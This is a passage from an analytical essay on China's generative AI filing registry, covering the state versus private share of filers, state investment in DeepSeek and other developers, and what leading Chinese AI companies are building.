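The delays are plausible. An app that called R1 through an API would have needed little development, so a review of two to three months would put its registration in April or May. A new model takes longer to build. If it appeared on the list in July after a review of two to five months, its developer had one to four months to build it, which is enough time to fine-tune an open-weight model but very little to train a base model from scratch. So if R1 did cause the summer surge, most of the new models were probably fine-tuned or already under way when R1 came out.

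The official totals rise at about the right times. Full filings went from 31 a month in the spring to 50 a month in July and August, then fell back to 37. Registrations averaged 25 a month between April and June, compared with 18 or 19 before and after. Qian could date each record and may have seen sharper peaks than these averages show.

However, the summer rise in filings may be seasonal. Filings rose from 24 a month in January and February 2026 to 62 a month in July and August, much as they had the year before, although there was no release like R1 in January 2026. The Chinese New Year holiday falls in January or February, so filings may start slowly each year and pick up by summer. Two years are too few to establish a seasonal pattern, and the 2026 rise may have had its own causes, but the summer of 2025 looks less unusual than it did when Qian was writing.

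The calendar explains the rise in registrations less well, because in 2026 they kept growing after the spring instead of falling back. But the 2025 bump was small, about 20 more apps than expected from the months on either side, and one busy provincial office could account for it.

Both rises were also smaller than the one that followed. In November and December 2025 companies completed 137 filings and 129 registrations, more than in any earlier two-month period on record. Qian's data end before most of these were completed. This surge came ten months after R1, too late to fit the delays Qian describes, so something else can evidently cause one. Officials may have finished pending cases before the end of the year, or companies may have hurried to meet a subsidy deadline.

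R1 probably led some companies to file, given how many were adopting DeepSeek at the time, but the dates alone are weak evidence of how many. A better test would be to count how many of the apps registered in spring 2025 run on DeepSeek. Apps must now name the model behind them, so a researcher could check those still available, although some may have switched models since.

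## Who files the models, private companies or the state?

Private companies file most of the models. The most exact figures come from Trivium China's spreadsheet, which had 3,739 records in April 2025. Of these, 834 (22%) belonged to organisations with ties to the Chinese state and 19 (0.5%) to foreign multinationals such as Amazon, IKEA and Samsung. The remaining 77% or so belonged to private Chinese companies.

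Private companies also lead in Qian's data, although the article's text gives no percentage. They include AI companies such as Alibaba, companies from other industries, such as the education group TAL, and a few foreign companies, such as Tesla.

The article does not define "state-affiliated" either. But Qian's discussion of state-affiliated filers includes Great Wall Motors, a carmaker in which the state holds only about 8% of the shares, so the definition seems broad. This makes the private lead more convincing, because a narrower definition would count companies like Great Wall as private.

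### Who counts as the state

Schaefer does give a definition. The owner of a tool counts as state-affiliated if it meets at least one of these conditions:

- The State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (SASAC), which oversees state companies, or one of its local counterparts owns or controls it.
- Another state agency, such as the Ministry of Public Security, controls it.
- It is a research body that the state backs or controls, such as the Chinese Academy of Sciences.
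- It is a company in which a state-controlled university has invested.
- A state-owned body or state investment fund holds shares in it alongside private investors.
- It is affiliated with a state media organisation, such as the People's Daily.

The condition on mixed ownership is the loosest because it sets no minimum stake. Schaefer says that the state's connection to many tools was slight, such as a small shareholding by a state-backed innovation fund, and that affiliation does not necessarily mean control. The share of records that the state controls is therefore probably well below 22%.

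Schaefer lists Huawei and ByteDance as private but expects many readers to disagree. Moving both to the state side would raise the state's share only from 22% to 23%, since Huawei has 10 records and ByteDance 20. Errors in identifying owners could matter more, because Schaefer checked only a sample of the results. Schaefer calls the 22% "a general figure, not a hard number".

Other writers have repeated the figure without its definition. Gradient Flow, for example, attributes the 22% to state-owned enterprises alone. This overstates their role, because the 834 records also include public laboratories, media groups and companies with a minor state shareholder. The three state telecom operators, Inspur and the Chinese Academy of Sciences are the best-known names in the group, but they hold only about 140 of the records. Most of the rest must belong to smaller or less prominent organisations.

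The state's share is higher in some provinces with few filings. In April 2025, state-affiliated bodies held three of Inner Mongolia's five records and four of Jilin's seven. Schaefer suspects that in less developed regions only government-affiliated bodies have the money for such projects, and that they will act on a political directive even when there is no obvious market. These numbers are too small to affect the national figure.

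### What state bodies file

The table gives examples from both studies.

| Type of body | Example | What it filed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Telecom operator | China Mobile | Jiutian, a base model, and tools such as code generators and car assistants |
| IT group | Inspur | Seven models, according to Qian |
| Other central state company | A company under the civil aviation authority | Qianran, a model for air travel |
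| Public laboratory | Shanghai AI Lab | General-purpose AI |
| University | Tongji University | CivilGPT, for civil engineering |
| Local government | Guangxi's regional information centre | China-ASEAN Legal LLM |
| State media | A joint venture of the People's Daily and the Chinese Academy of Sciences | Baize, which scans text, audio and video for censorship, fraud and copyright |
| Public hospitals | Five assistants | Answers to medical questions |
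| State-controlled banks | Seven assistants | Customer service |

CivilGPT fits Qian's claim that state bodies mostly fill gaps that private companies ignore. So does the legal model from Guangxi, which is meant to help China and South-East Asian countries coordinate their laws and recognise each other's legal decisions. Few private companies would see much of a market for such a model.

Healthcare does not fit this pattern. Schaefer found 203 health records and described the field as the most competitive outside general-purpose technology. Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance and Baidu had all filed health tools, and so had China Mobile, Inspur and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Finance had 132 records. In both fields, state bodies work alongside private companies, and a state bank probably launches a customer service chatbot for much the same reasons as a private one.

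Qian's claim that state bodies have used AI narrowly is better supported. Most of the tools they deployed answer questions. Only three entries resembled AI agents, programs that can carry out a task in several steps on their own. One came from Inspur, one from Great Wall Motors, and the third was an assistant for the World AI Conference. Qian writes that up to 2025 state bodies were still "scratching the surface" of what the central government asks of them in its AI Plus plan.

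The hospital and bank assistants are also few, together making up 12 of the roughly 300 registered apps, or about 4%. However, the registry is a poor guide to how much hospitals and banks use AI, because the Interim Measures exempt tools that only their staff use.

### The most active state companies

Qian's counts for China Mobile, China Telecom and Inspur are much lower than Schaefer's, mainly because they seem to leave out deep synthesis filings. Schaefer also counted each record separately when several covered the same model, and China Mobile made a series of filings for Jiutian alone.

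The two counts are much closer as shares of their totals. Qian's 15 models for the three companies are about 2.5% of the roughly 600 services that had completed the full filing, assuming all 15 are on that list. Schaefer's 107 records are 2.9% of a total of 3,739. Both shares are small, even though the three are among the most active state companies.

### Who builds the state's models

Organisations sometimes file models that they did not build themselves. Schaefer looked into several models from state-owned enterprises and concluded that only China Mobile's were truly developed in-house.

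PetroChina's Kunlun model has 70 billion parameters, the weights that training adjusts. According to state media, PetroChina built it with help from China Mobile, Huawei and iFlytek, an AI company known for speech recognition. The dairy company Mengniu said it developed MengniuGPT, which answers nutrition and health questions, "jointly with technology partners".

Soon after DeepSeek's breakthrough, State Grid announced that it would improve its own model, Guangming, through distillation, which means training a model on the output of a stronger one. Schaefer took this as a sign that Guangming was weaker than DeepSeek's model.

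All three models count as state filings, although private engineers contributed to at least one of them. Conversely, a private company in Ningxia filed Xiyan, a chatbot that lets residents look up their social security and housing fund records. It counts as a private filing even though it delivers a government service. The registry does not show how common either arrangement is, so the 22% measures who files and is only a rough guide to who does or pays for the work.

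State companies bring funding to these partnerships, along with the chance to test AI on a large scale in industry, according to Schaefer. Another copy of Trivium China's report also lists data that nobody else holds. The civil aviation authority, for instance, is the only body that can combine passenger data from all the airlines. Its 30-billion-parameter Qianran model uses that data to answer travellers' questions about tickets, predict crowds at airports and identify "risky passenger behavior". Even a private developer with better engineers could not have built the same model without the authority's cooperation. In fields like this, the state has more influence than its number of filings suggests.

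The public laboratories, by contrast, do original work. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and its affiliates had at least 30 records in April 2025, and Schaefer considered many of the projects innovative. In 2022 the academy set up a research institute to build Zidong Taichu, which it describes as a trillion-parameter model with low power consumption. A company that began inside the academy filed Yayi, a 300-billion-parameter model supposedly built on Chinese technology alone. Pengcheng National Laboratory in Guangdong filed a 200-billion-parameter base model, and Zhejiang Laboratory filed GeoGPT, for geographic research.

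These projects weaken Qian's claim that state bodies are not mainly competing to build the most capable models, because several laboratories have tried to build large general-purpose ones. The filings are weaker evidence that they succeeded. Parameter counts measure a model's size rather than its performance, and neither Qian nor Schaefer reports how well these models perform against DeepSeek or Qwen.

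### Has the state's role grown since?

Qian writes that the dominance of private companies "remains relatively steady over the years". More than half of the entries now on the generative AI lists are newer than the data Qian used. The lists grew from 917 filed services and registered apps at the start of November 2025 to 2,200 a year later. The CAC's announcements do not separate state filers from private ones, so it is impossible to tell from the official totals whether the balance has changed.

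State filers are very unlikely to have overtaken private ones, though. If they held 22% of the 917 entries, as they did in Schaefer's larger set, they would have needed about 70% of everything added since to reach half of the 2,200. A smaller change is quite possible. If state filers had made up 40% of the new entries, for example, their overall share would have risen from 22% to about 33%.

There is much better evidence that state companies are using more AI internally. In February 2025, Premier Li Qiang urged central state-owned enterprises, the large companies that the national SASAC oversees, to spend more on AI and experiment with it. By September 2026, they had helped build more than 100 industry-specific models based on China Telecom's Xingchen and China Mobile's Jiutian, according to Chen's *央企“AI+”专项行动落地百个标杆场景* (2026), a Beijing News report on a SASAC press conference. SASAC has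 also published about 100 examples of AI use in 20 sectors for other companies to learn from.

At the steelmaker Baowu, for example, AI controls a furnace from mixing the ingredients to pouring off the slag. Science and Technology Daily's *'AI+' Initiative Powers Intelligent Transformation* (2026) puts the gain at tens of millions of yuan a year. This use goes well beyond the chatbots in Qian's data. But a furnace controller has no public users, so Baowu would not normally have to file it. State companies could therefore adopt a lot of AI of this kind without changing their share of the registry.

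Universities have internal models too. In May 2026 Peking University was using its own form to register AI projects on campus. The form records whether a project trains a base model, fine-tunes one or builds an application, and whether its users are the developers alone, one department, the whole university or the public. Only projects open to the public would normally need to be filed with the CAC.

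State companies may also be starting to get AI from each other. The train manufacturer CRRC built its model for railway equipment with AI from China Telecom, another state company, and Chen reports that the model made CRRC's production lines 15% more flexible. Earlier, Huawei and iFlytek had helped PetroChina, and State Grid had turned to DeepSeek. If many of the 100 or so industry models follow CRRC's example, state companies now depend less on private developers than they did when Schaefer was writing.

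It is hard to tell how far this has gone. SASAC, which is responsible for these companies, chose the examples, and its figures do not show how many state companies still use DeepSeek or Qwen. Its shared platform for developers hosts more than 30,000 models, over 13 times the number of entries on the CAC's generative AI lists, but most are probably copies or variants of open-weight models.

SASAC intends to push state companies further into AI. In July 2026 it released a second batch of recommended uses and datasets and started a joint project on AI software for state companies, according to Yicai's *国务院国资委发布2026央企人工智能战略性高价值场景等系列成果* (2026). In its plan for 2026 to 2030, it tells central state-owned enterprises to take the lead in spreading AI across industries, according to Xinhua's *China's central SOEs set priorities in push to sharpen core competitiveness* (2026).

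Central state-owned enterprises have increased their research spending only slightly despite this activity. In the first eight months of 2026, they spent 591 billion yuan on research and development of all kinds, 2.7% more than a year earlier. They may have moved money to AI from other research, or paid for AI out of their operating and construction budgets. But the total gives little sign that they are trying to match the leading private developers.

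## How much state money and ownership lies behind the private companies?

State investors supplied about 19% of the money DeepSeek raised in 2026. Across China, they supply most of the capital institutions commit to private-equity funds. The registry doesn't show this funding, because each record lists the company that filed a model but not its shareholders or funders. Some of the companies Qian and Schaefer count as private may therefore have received state money.

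How much state money matters depends on what the state gets for it. A state body that owns shares in a company has a claim on its profits but may have no vote. A city that pays part of a company's computing bill gets no ownership in return. An official who can hold up a company's licence may have more influence over it than a shareholder with 5%. Ownership, votes, funding and informal influence often go together, but at DeepSeek they don't.

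### DeepSeek's first outside money

When Qian's article appeared in January 2026, DeepSeek had no outside investors. Its money came from High-Flyer, a hedge fund that DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, also founded, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*.

In June 2026 DeepSeek raised about 51 billion yuan, or more than $7 billion. Its founder, Liang, was the largest investor, with about 20 billion yuan, according to Jiang's *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (2026). Some people had expected the state's semiconductor fund to lead the round. Tencent put in about 10 billion and the battery maker CATL about 5 billion. The National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, a state fund usually called the national AI fund, invested about 980 million, roughly 2% of the total, according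 to 郑's *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (2026).

Most of the outside investors put their money into a limited partnership, which held the DeepSeek shares, instead of buying shares directly. In such a partnership the limited partners supply the capital and the general partner, which Liang controls in this case, makes the decisions. *DeepSeek Closes Record $7 Billion-Plus Funding with Unusual Deal Structure* (Yang, Liu and Osawa, 2026), published by the technology news site The Information, first reported the deal. According to Reuters' summary of that report, *China's DeepSeek closes over US$7 billion funding with unusual deal structure*, the investors received no votes and may not sell for five years. The only exception was the national AI fund, which invested directly, received votes and could sell at any time. Reuters could not immediately verify the report.

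China's company register has since confirmed part of the report. In July it listed the national AI fund as a direct shareholder with about 0.28% of DeepSeek, while a partnership held 8.52% on behalf of the other outside investors (东方财富网's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026)). The register entry does not cover votes or lock-ups, so The Information's reporting is still the evidence for those terms. The report is plausible, because shareholders in a Chinese limited company vote in proportion to their capital unless its articles say otherwise. But a 0.28% vote cannot decide anything without special rights.

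### The second round

DeepSeek began raising money again in July. It first wanted 50 billion yuan but raised 105.5 billion, or nearly $16 billion, from almost 30 investors. Chinese AI companies together have usually raised less than that in a year, with Fortune (2026) putting the annual total at $10 billion to $11 billion since 2024. The deal valued DeepSeek at about 615.5 billion yuan.

The state's share of the money rose from 2% in the first round to 27% in the second, according to *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光* (东方财富网, 2026), which also relays reporting from The Information. Readers can check this figure against the company register, which lists the partners in the new partnership and the share each contributed. *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (杨, 2026) goes through that list. The amounts below are estimates based on Tencent's 9.57% share and its reported 10 billion yuan.

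| State investor | Share of the partnership | Approximate amount (yuan) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| China Mobile | 7.65% | 8 billion |
| CITIC Securities, a brokerage | 7.65% | 8 billion |
| A fund linked to China Life, an insurer | 4.78% | 5 billion |
| China Telecom | 2.87% | 3 billion |
| Two investors linked to CICC, an investment bank | 1.91% | 2 billion |

The national AI fund invested another 1 billion yuan directly. Together these investments make up about 26% of the round, so the reported 27% looks right.

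Two of these investors, China Mobile and China Telecom, also file their own models. Both now hold small stakes in a private developer whose models are far better known than theirs.

After the second round, DeepSeek had five direct shareholders, according to 川观新闻's *梁文锋股权被稀释！深度求索工商变更落地，DeepSeek前五大股东曝光* (2026):

| Shareholder | Stake |
| --- | --- |
| Ningbo Cheng'en, a partnership | 49.70% |
| Liang Wenfeng | 25.60% |
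| Hangzhou Chengyan, the second-round investors' partnership | 17.27% |
| Hangzhou Chengli, the first-round investors' partnership | 7.04% |
| National AI fund | 0.39% |

IT之家's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026) estimates that Liang owns about 67% of the company, including indirect holdings. Most of the indirect stake must come through Ningbo Cheng'en, since the two investors' partnerships are too small to account for it.

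State investors put up 19% of the money but own only about 5% of DeepSeek. Their share of the second round gives them between 4% and 5% of the company, and the national AI fund's first investment adds about 0.2%. Only the fund's 0.39% stake reportedly carries votes. The state's full economic interest is probably somewhat higher, because these figures leave out any public money inside the private funds that invested.

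Liang owns 99% of Hangzhou Chengce, the general partner of both investors' partnerships. The company holds only 0.0001% of the second partnership but manages the whole 17.27% stake. China Mobile paid roughly 8 billion yuan for a claim on DeepSeek's future value but, as far as the reported terms show, has no say in what DeepSeek does.

DeepSeek also seems to have had more bargaining power than its investors. People close to the deal told 杨 that it vetted investors, gave them little information and refused almost every request to change the terms. Some state funders stayed out because their rules barred them from investing through such a structure. If the state had dictated the deal, it would presumably have changed the structure to suit them.

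The state can also influence a company without holding votes. DeepSeek has reportedly hired CITIC Securities to prepare a listing on Shanghai's STAR Market, and aims to submit its prospectus by the end of 2026 and list in 2027, according to 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？*. The listing will need approval from the exchange and the securities regulator, which gives DeepSeek good reason to stay on friendly terms with the government. Its investors want that approval too, since an early listing would release them from the five-year lock-up.

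The new shareholders also show a problem with classifying companies as either private or state-affiliated. DeepSeek was private in April 2025. Schaefer's definition sets no minimum stake, so the company became state-affiliated in the summer of 2026, when the national AI fund bought 0.28% of it, even though its founder kept control. A future count using the same definition could show a growing state sector even if the same people were building the same models.

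### Z.ai and golden shares

State money reached Z.ai earlier, in March 2025, when the company was still called Zhipu and raised funds from state-owned investors in Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu. The three cities are in different provinces, and each hopes to attract AI companies. *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips*, a South China Morning Post report (Chen, 2026), names the Chinese state as an investor in both Zhipu and DeepSeek.

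The large platforms need less outside capital, but the state has sometimes bought tiny stakes in their subsidiaries for reasons other than funding. A "special management share", or golden share, is usually about 1% of a subsidiary and carries rights that an ordinary 1% stake would not, such as a board seat. In April 2021 a company owned by three state bodies, including a fund that the CAC had helped to set up, took 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and could appoint one of its three directors. In January 2023 the Financial Times reported that a unit of the same fund had bought 1% of an Alibaba media subsidiary.

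A golden share lets officials see inside the company and gives them a say in its decisions, particularly about content. ByteDance has described its golden share as a common arrangement for Chinese news and information platforms that does not affect its business abroad. The state's financial interest in these cases is negligible, but its influence may be considerable. State investors own about five times as much of DeepSeek but seem to have less formal power there.

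It is unclear whether golden shares affect AI development. The CAC's filing tests already cover content, so it does not need a director to police that. A director could matter more for decisions outside the filing process, such as whether to spend money on a larger model or on shopping tools. There is little public evidence that directors have used golden shares to influence such decisions.

### Who pays for venture capital?

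Start-ups without a rich founder usually turn to venture capital, and most of the money in Chinese venture capital funds now comes from the state. Chen reports that in 2025 state-affiliated investors supplied more than 90% of the committed capital that the data company Zerone tracked in China's private-equity market, up from just under 79% in 2021.

The 90% figure covers money that institutions promise to private-equity and venture capital funds, which invest in chips, medicines, cars and much else, so it does not mean that the state paid for 90% of Chinese AI. It leaves out what companies spend from their own profits, which is how Alibaba and Tencent can pay for their models. It also leaves out companies' direct investments in one another and founders' own money, such as Liang's 20 billion yuan.

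Zerone also defines the state broadly. Its figure combines government money with money from state-controlled institutions, according to Laoyaoba, a Chinese technology news site. A state-controlled company that invests in a fund to make a profit counts the same as a provincial government that wants to build up a local industry.

The state's share rose partly because other investors cut their commitments more than the state did. Institutions committed about 2 trillion yuan in 2021 and 1.28 trillion in 2024, according to Zerone's (执中) annual report on these investors, *中国私募股权市场出资人解读报告2025* (2025). The state's share in 2024 was 88.8%, so its commitments fell by more than a quarter over those three years, from about 1.6 trillion yuan to 1.1 trillion, while everyone else's fell by about two-thirds. The total started to grow again in 2025, reaching 1.4 trillion yuan by the end of November, according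 to a later Zerone presentation.

Foreign investors had pulled out on an even larger scale. Their share of the capital raised in this market fell from 91% in 2006 to 2% in 2025, according to *China's VC/PE Market Transformed by the Rise of State-owned Capital* by Kwan, an economist at the Japanese research institute RIETI. Kwan blames Chinese regulation of data and internet platforms as well as tension with the United States.

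Kwan thinks the change has turned the market into a way of directing capital to sectors the government has chosen. State-owned firms now manage about 70% of the money in these funds, and state investors judge the funds more by their contribution to policy than by their returns. To attract private investors, government funds often agree to be paid last, so the public takes the first losses if an investment fails.

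Kwan also describes state managers as cautious. They have a legal duty to preserve state assets, so they prefer established companies to risky young ones, and they may need several agencies to approve a deal. DeepSeek fits this description well, since state investors put in about 1 billion yuan in June 2026 and about 28 billion in October, long after R1 had made the company famous.

### What government funds invest in

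The most detailed study of these funds, *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024), suggests that they used to take more risks. It combined commercial investment databases with company registration records to trace the investments of 1,863 government funds up to mid-2023. Because 73% of the money went first into other funds, some of which invested in yet more funds, the economists had to follow it through as many as four layers to link more than 90% of it to operating companies.

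Government funds had invested $184 billion in 9,623 AI companies. The study defined AI loosely, by searching companies' registered descriptions for terms such as "big data", "robotics" and "automation", and 1.4 million companies matched. Fewer than 1% of them had received money from a government fund, although these presumably included many of the larger ones.

Government funds were more evenly spread across the country than private funds and chose companies with weaker records. Before the investment, companies that private funds chose had produced, on average, three times as much software as those that government funds chose. Companies with government money then grew faster, increasing their software output by about 500% by the end of 2023. But they had started from a lower level, and companies with private money still produced more in total.

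These results are evidence against the idea that officials simply waste the money or give it to friends. But they do not show that the money caused the growth, because government funds may have picked companies that would have grown anyway. Beraja and colleagues say that more evidence is needed to judge whether the innovation was worth the cost, and warn that officials' wide discretion creates a risk of corruption.

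Beraja and colleagues also studied 4,115 AI companies that had received both government and private money. In about 71% of cases, the government fund invested first. Private funds were more likely to follow when a government fund had invested in the company directly than when it had invested through another fund. The researchers infer that private investors treat the government fund's choice of a company as a signal, perhaps that the company will do well under future policy. If so, a government fund with a small stake and no control can still influence which companies attract private money.

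Because the data end in 2023, they cover almost none of the period in which companies filed the generative AI services that Qian counted. But both datasets contain company names, so a researcher could combine them to work out how many of the private filers had government money behind them, including money that arrived through several layers of funds. Checking only direct shareholders would miss most of that money.

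### Does the money bring control?

Qian's defenders can reasonably reply that a minority shareholder can rarely tell a company what to build, and that DeepSeek's founder has kept control through two very large rounds of funding. The state money also comes from many separate funds that often work against one another. Local government funds commonly require the funds they invest in to spend a multiple of the government's contribution on local companies. Kwan complains that this leads governments to duplicate one another's investments in the same industries. The duplication is a serious waste, but it is also what one would expect if nobody were coordinating the governments.

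Chen and Kwan would answer that the funds take their priorities from the same source. In July 2026 Xi Jinping urged investors to put money into "hard technology" early and for the long term, and fund managers in any province would understand what he wanted. So separate funds can push an economy in one direction without coordinating their deals.

The evidence suggests that this influence is strongest on the choice of industry, though even there it is hard to measure. In the study by Beraja and colleagues, AI made up 23% of government funds' investments and 21% of private funds'. Either the government funds wanted much the same investments as private investors did, or the private funds had learned to follow the government. The influence on what a particular company builds seems much weaker. The reported terms of DeepSeek's two funding rounds give no state investor a say over its next model.

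Qian's claim that private companies lead development therefore still holds, as long as "private" describes who runs a company and does the work. It does not show that those companies are financially independent of the state, and DeepSeek was much closer to being so in January 2026 than it is now. The race narrative's description of Chinese AI as "government-backed" has become more accurate since Qian criticised it, although the backing has so far given the state very few votes in the companies.

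## What are China's leading AI developers building?

China's leading developers are building both general-purpose models and a wide range of commercial products, but only the products are easy to count in the registry. Qian concludes from the deep synthesis filings that most of these companies specialise instead of racing to build the most capable models. The filings support the claim that most of them specialise, but the claim that they aren't racing is much weaker, because some of the companies that look most commercial in the registry also make some of China's strongest models.

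### Products in the deep synthesis filings

Alibaba's filings cover the widest range of uses, including business software, media and general technology, but Qian finds that online shopping is the company's priority. Tencent concentrates on entertainment, its traditional strength. ByteDance has built AI tools into its workplace software Lark and its short-video app Douyin. Baidu's filings also spread across several sectors. All four companies have filed at least one tool for office or business use.

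The large companies mostly add AI to services people already use. Start-ups have no such services to build on, so they file in fewer areas. Most offer either general models or tools for one or two fields, such as healthcare and finance. Among the start-ups, MiniMax and Z.ai have the most filings for general technology.

All four large companies offer virtual humans, which Qian takes as a sign that they expect to make money from livestreaming. The same technology can be used in AI companions and in assistants for people with disabilities. MiniMax is working with Zhiyuan Robotics on robots that hold conversations.

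Almost all the leading developers split their filings about evenly between services for businesses and services for consumers. The true share of business services is probably higher, since a tool built for a single client does not appear in the registry. Across all the companies in Trivium China's spreadsheet, only 1,104 of 3,739 records (30%) were business tools that other developers could access through an API. The leading developers therefore seem to sell to businesses more than the typical filer does, which makes sense if many smaller companies build their apps on the leaders' models.

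### Who filed first?

Alibaba was the first major developer to launch generative AI services, in 2022. Z.ai and MiniMax filed models nearly a year before the other start-ups. A wave of developers followed in mid-2023, and most of the remaining frontier developers first filed in the second half of 2024 or shortly before.

Qian suggests that the state may have coordinated the 2023 wave. A simpler explanation is that the deep synthesis rules took effect that January and the Interim Measures in August, which gave many companies a new legal reason to file at about the same time.

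Qian also reads the early filings by Z.ai and MiniMax as evidence that they were ahead in technology and in dealing with regulators. The dates are weaker evidence about technology, because a company can spend years on research before it has anything to file. DeepSeek and Moonshot filed later and went on to build two of China's best-known models.

In 2025 the leading developers filed fewer new models. Qian thinks they had settled on their main models and were working to improve them, and that DeepSeek's success had shifted the competition from quantity to quality. This is plausible, but it is a problem for the argument about specialisation, because the registry rarely records new versions of a model. The work Qian believes mattered most in 2025 is therefore largely missing from the data.

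### Specialisation or a scramble?

Schaefer's view that Chinese companies were still fighting over core technology rests on a breakdown of the 3,739 records by sector:

| Category | Records | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Multimedia | 1,114 | 30% |
| General-purpose AI | 939 | 25% |
| Education | 222 | 6% |
| Health | 203 | 5% |
| E-commerce | 151 | 4% |
| Office productivity | 139 | 4% |
| Finance | 132 | 4% |
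| All other sectors | 839 | 22% |

Trivium China treats the two largest categories as "foundational" and puts their combined share at 54%, although the figures add up to about 55%. With 971 tools carrying "large model" in their names, the competition also looked widely dispersed. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, warned in 2023 that China needed a million AI applications, not "100 large models". Schaefer thought the industry had since moved further in the wrong direction.

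The foundational share is a majority only if it includes multimedia. Without multimedia, it falls to 25%. The multimedia category includes face-swapping apps, voice changers and tools that remove background noise, many of which are ordinary consumer products. Qian treats video, image and audio generation as a form of specialisation, because the companies are working on something other than large text models. The same video tool can therefore support Schaefer's account or Qian's, depending on how the researcher classifies it.

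The classification is also approximate, since DeepSeek's model made it and Schaefer checked only 500 of the choices by hand, about 13% of the total. A mathematics tutor built on a company's own large model could reasonably count as education or as general-purpose AI, but it had to go in one category. Schaefer gave no error rate. If one tool in ten were in the wrong category, the foundational share could in principle drop below half, although mistakes in opposite directions would partly cancel out.

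Meituan's work also supports Schaefer's view that large companies prefer to own their core technology. The company is best known for food delivery, but it has built a language model with 560 billion parameters, according to *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026). Meituan had only five records in Trivium China's spreadsheet, so it would have looked like a minor developer judging by the number of filings.

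### From filings to strategy

The registry gives a shopping assistant and a flagship model one row each. Suppose a company spends 90% of its AI budget on one large model and the rest on 19 small commercial features for its apps. If it files all of them, 95% of its records will be for those features. A researcher could accurately describe the company's filings as specialised, but would be wrong to infer that specialised products are its priority.

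Alibaba has the broadest range of commercial filings, and its open-weight models also rank highly. In December 2025 Stanford HAI listed the 25 highest-rated open-weight models on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from different models and vote for the better one. Nine came from Alibaba and seven from DeepSeek, the start-up that prompted talk abroad of an AI race. However, several of Alibaba's nine were variants of one another, and companies can tune their models to do well in such rankings.

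Stanford HAI explains the contrast between the two companies differently. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai have less money and computing power, so they concentrate on one flagship model at a time. Alibaba has its own cloud business and can afford to maintain models of many sizes and types. On this account, Alibaba's wide range of models reflects its resources and does not show that it cares less about building frontier models.

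### Where the money and jobs go

Spending is a better test of priorities than filings. The research group Epoch AI could break down the expenses of only three AI companies, because the others disclose too little. Two of them are MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to publish detailed accounts before they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. The third is Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, whose figures come from press reports and are less certain. All amounts are in millions of dollars:

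| | MiniMax (January to September 2025) | Z.ai (January to June 2025) | Anthropic (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | 53 | 27 | 4,500 |
| Total expenses | 314 | 312 | 9,700 |
| Computing for research and development | 142 (45%) | 183 (59%) | 4,100 (42%) |
| Computing to serve users | 38 (12%) | 9 (3%) | 2,700 (28%) |

Both Chinese start-ups spent more on computing for research than on anything else, so most of their effort was going into developing models. This computing took up a slightly larger share of expenses at MiniMax than at Anthropic, and a much larger share at Z.ai. The figures do not show how much went to text models, and MiniMax also develops video and audio models. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* finds that the companies spent more of this money on experiments and other preparatory work than on the final training of models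 they released.

Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). A company with so much less computing power may make cheaper, more specialised products because it cannot afford to compete in every area. Its filings would look the same if it had specialised by choice.

For Alibaba and ByteDance, the best available evidence is who they want to hire. Wu and colleagues examined 1,604 job postings at six Chinese companies in June 2026 and checked whether each company was recruiting in eight areas of AI:

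| Company | Areas with open jobs | Which areas |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | 2 | Coding, role-play |
| Moonshot | 3 | Coding, images and video, voice |
| MiniMax | 4 | Role-play, science, images and video, voice |
| Z.ai | 6 | All except cars and wearable devices |
| ByteDance | 7 | All except cars |
| Alibaba | 8 | All, including voice assistants for cars |

Qian's account would predict this order, with the platform companies at the broad end and DeepSeek and Moonshot at the narrow end. The entries for ByteDance and Alibaba cover Seed and Qwen, the teams that build their main models, so even those teams work on much more than text.

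The table has the same weakness as the registry, because one vacancy for a car assistant counts as much as dozens for a language model. Companies may also do important work without advertising vacancies for it. MiniMax had none for coding agents, although it had recently released M3, a model designed for coding and for AI agents. The postings show that Alibaba and ByteDance have broad interests, but without accounts like those of MiniMax and Z.ai, it is impossible to say how much either company spends on frontier models.

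### What DeepSeek and Moonshot want

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, described the company's aims to investors at a four-hour online meeting in May 2026, and a transcript leaked in July. 刘 (2026), in *梁文锋4小时投资会讲话流出*, reported on a copy more than 34,000 characters long and asked DeepSeek to confirm it, but got no answer before publication. Huxiu published a version in *来自微信群的“梁文锋谈话实录”* (2026), warning that software had transcribed the recording and might have got names and numbers wrong.

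The gist of the leak is probably reliable, because a month before it a source had told Jiang that Liang spoke repeatedly of AGI at the meeting and said DeepSeek was interested only in making its models more intelligent.

According to the transcript, Liang regards AGI as DeepSeek's main goal and sees several steps towards it. The current step is agents. The next is continual learning, which would let a model keep learning from its work after its initial training. Models could then help develop their own successors, and eventually AI would control robots that do housework or care for the elderly. Liang still believes that larger models work better, and names computing power as the only real gap with the United States.

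This plan leaves little room for specialised products. According to Elsewhere's *梁文锋四小时投资人会议上都说了什么？* (2026), a collection of remarks from the meeting, Liang called products a by-product of the work on AGI. DeepSeek gives general agents priority over agents for finance or medicine. It wants its next models to be useful to its own developers first, because Liang considers this the fastest route to AGI.

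DeepSeek's behaviour fits its founder's talk of grand ambitions, although he has good reason to talk that way while raising money. Liang says the company made no great effort to keep or charge the users who rushed to its chatbot in early 2025. Wu and colleagues found only one sales job among its 47 postings.

It is unclear how images and video fit into DeepSeek's plans. Liang described handling them as a component of a product rather than the core of intelligence, and said video generation was not a priority. But *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account by Graylin, Triolo and colleagues of the World AI Conference in Shanghai that July, says DeepSeek is moving towards models that combine several media because it thinks AGI requires them.

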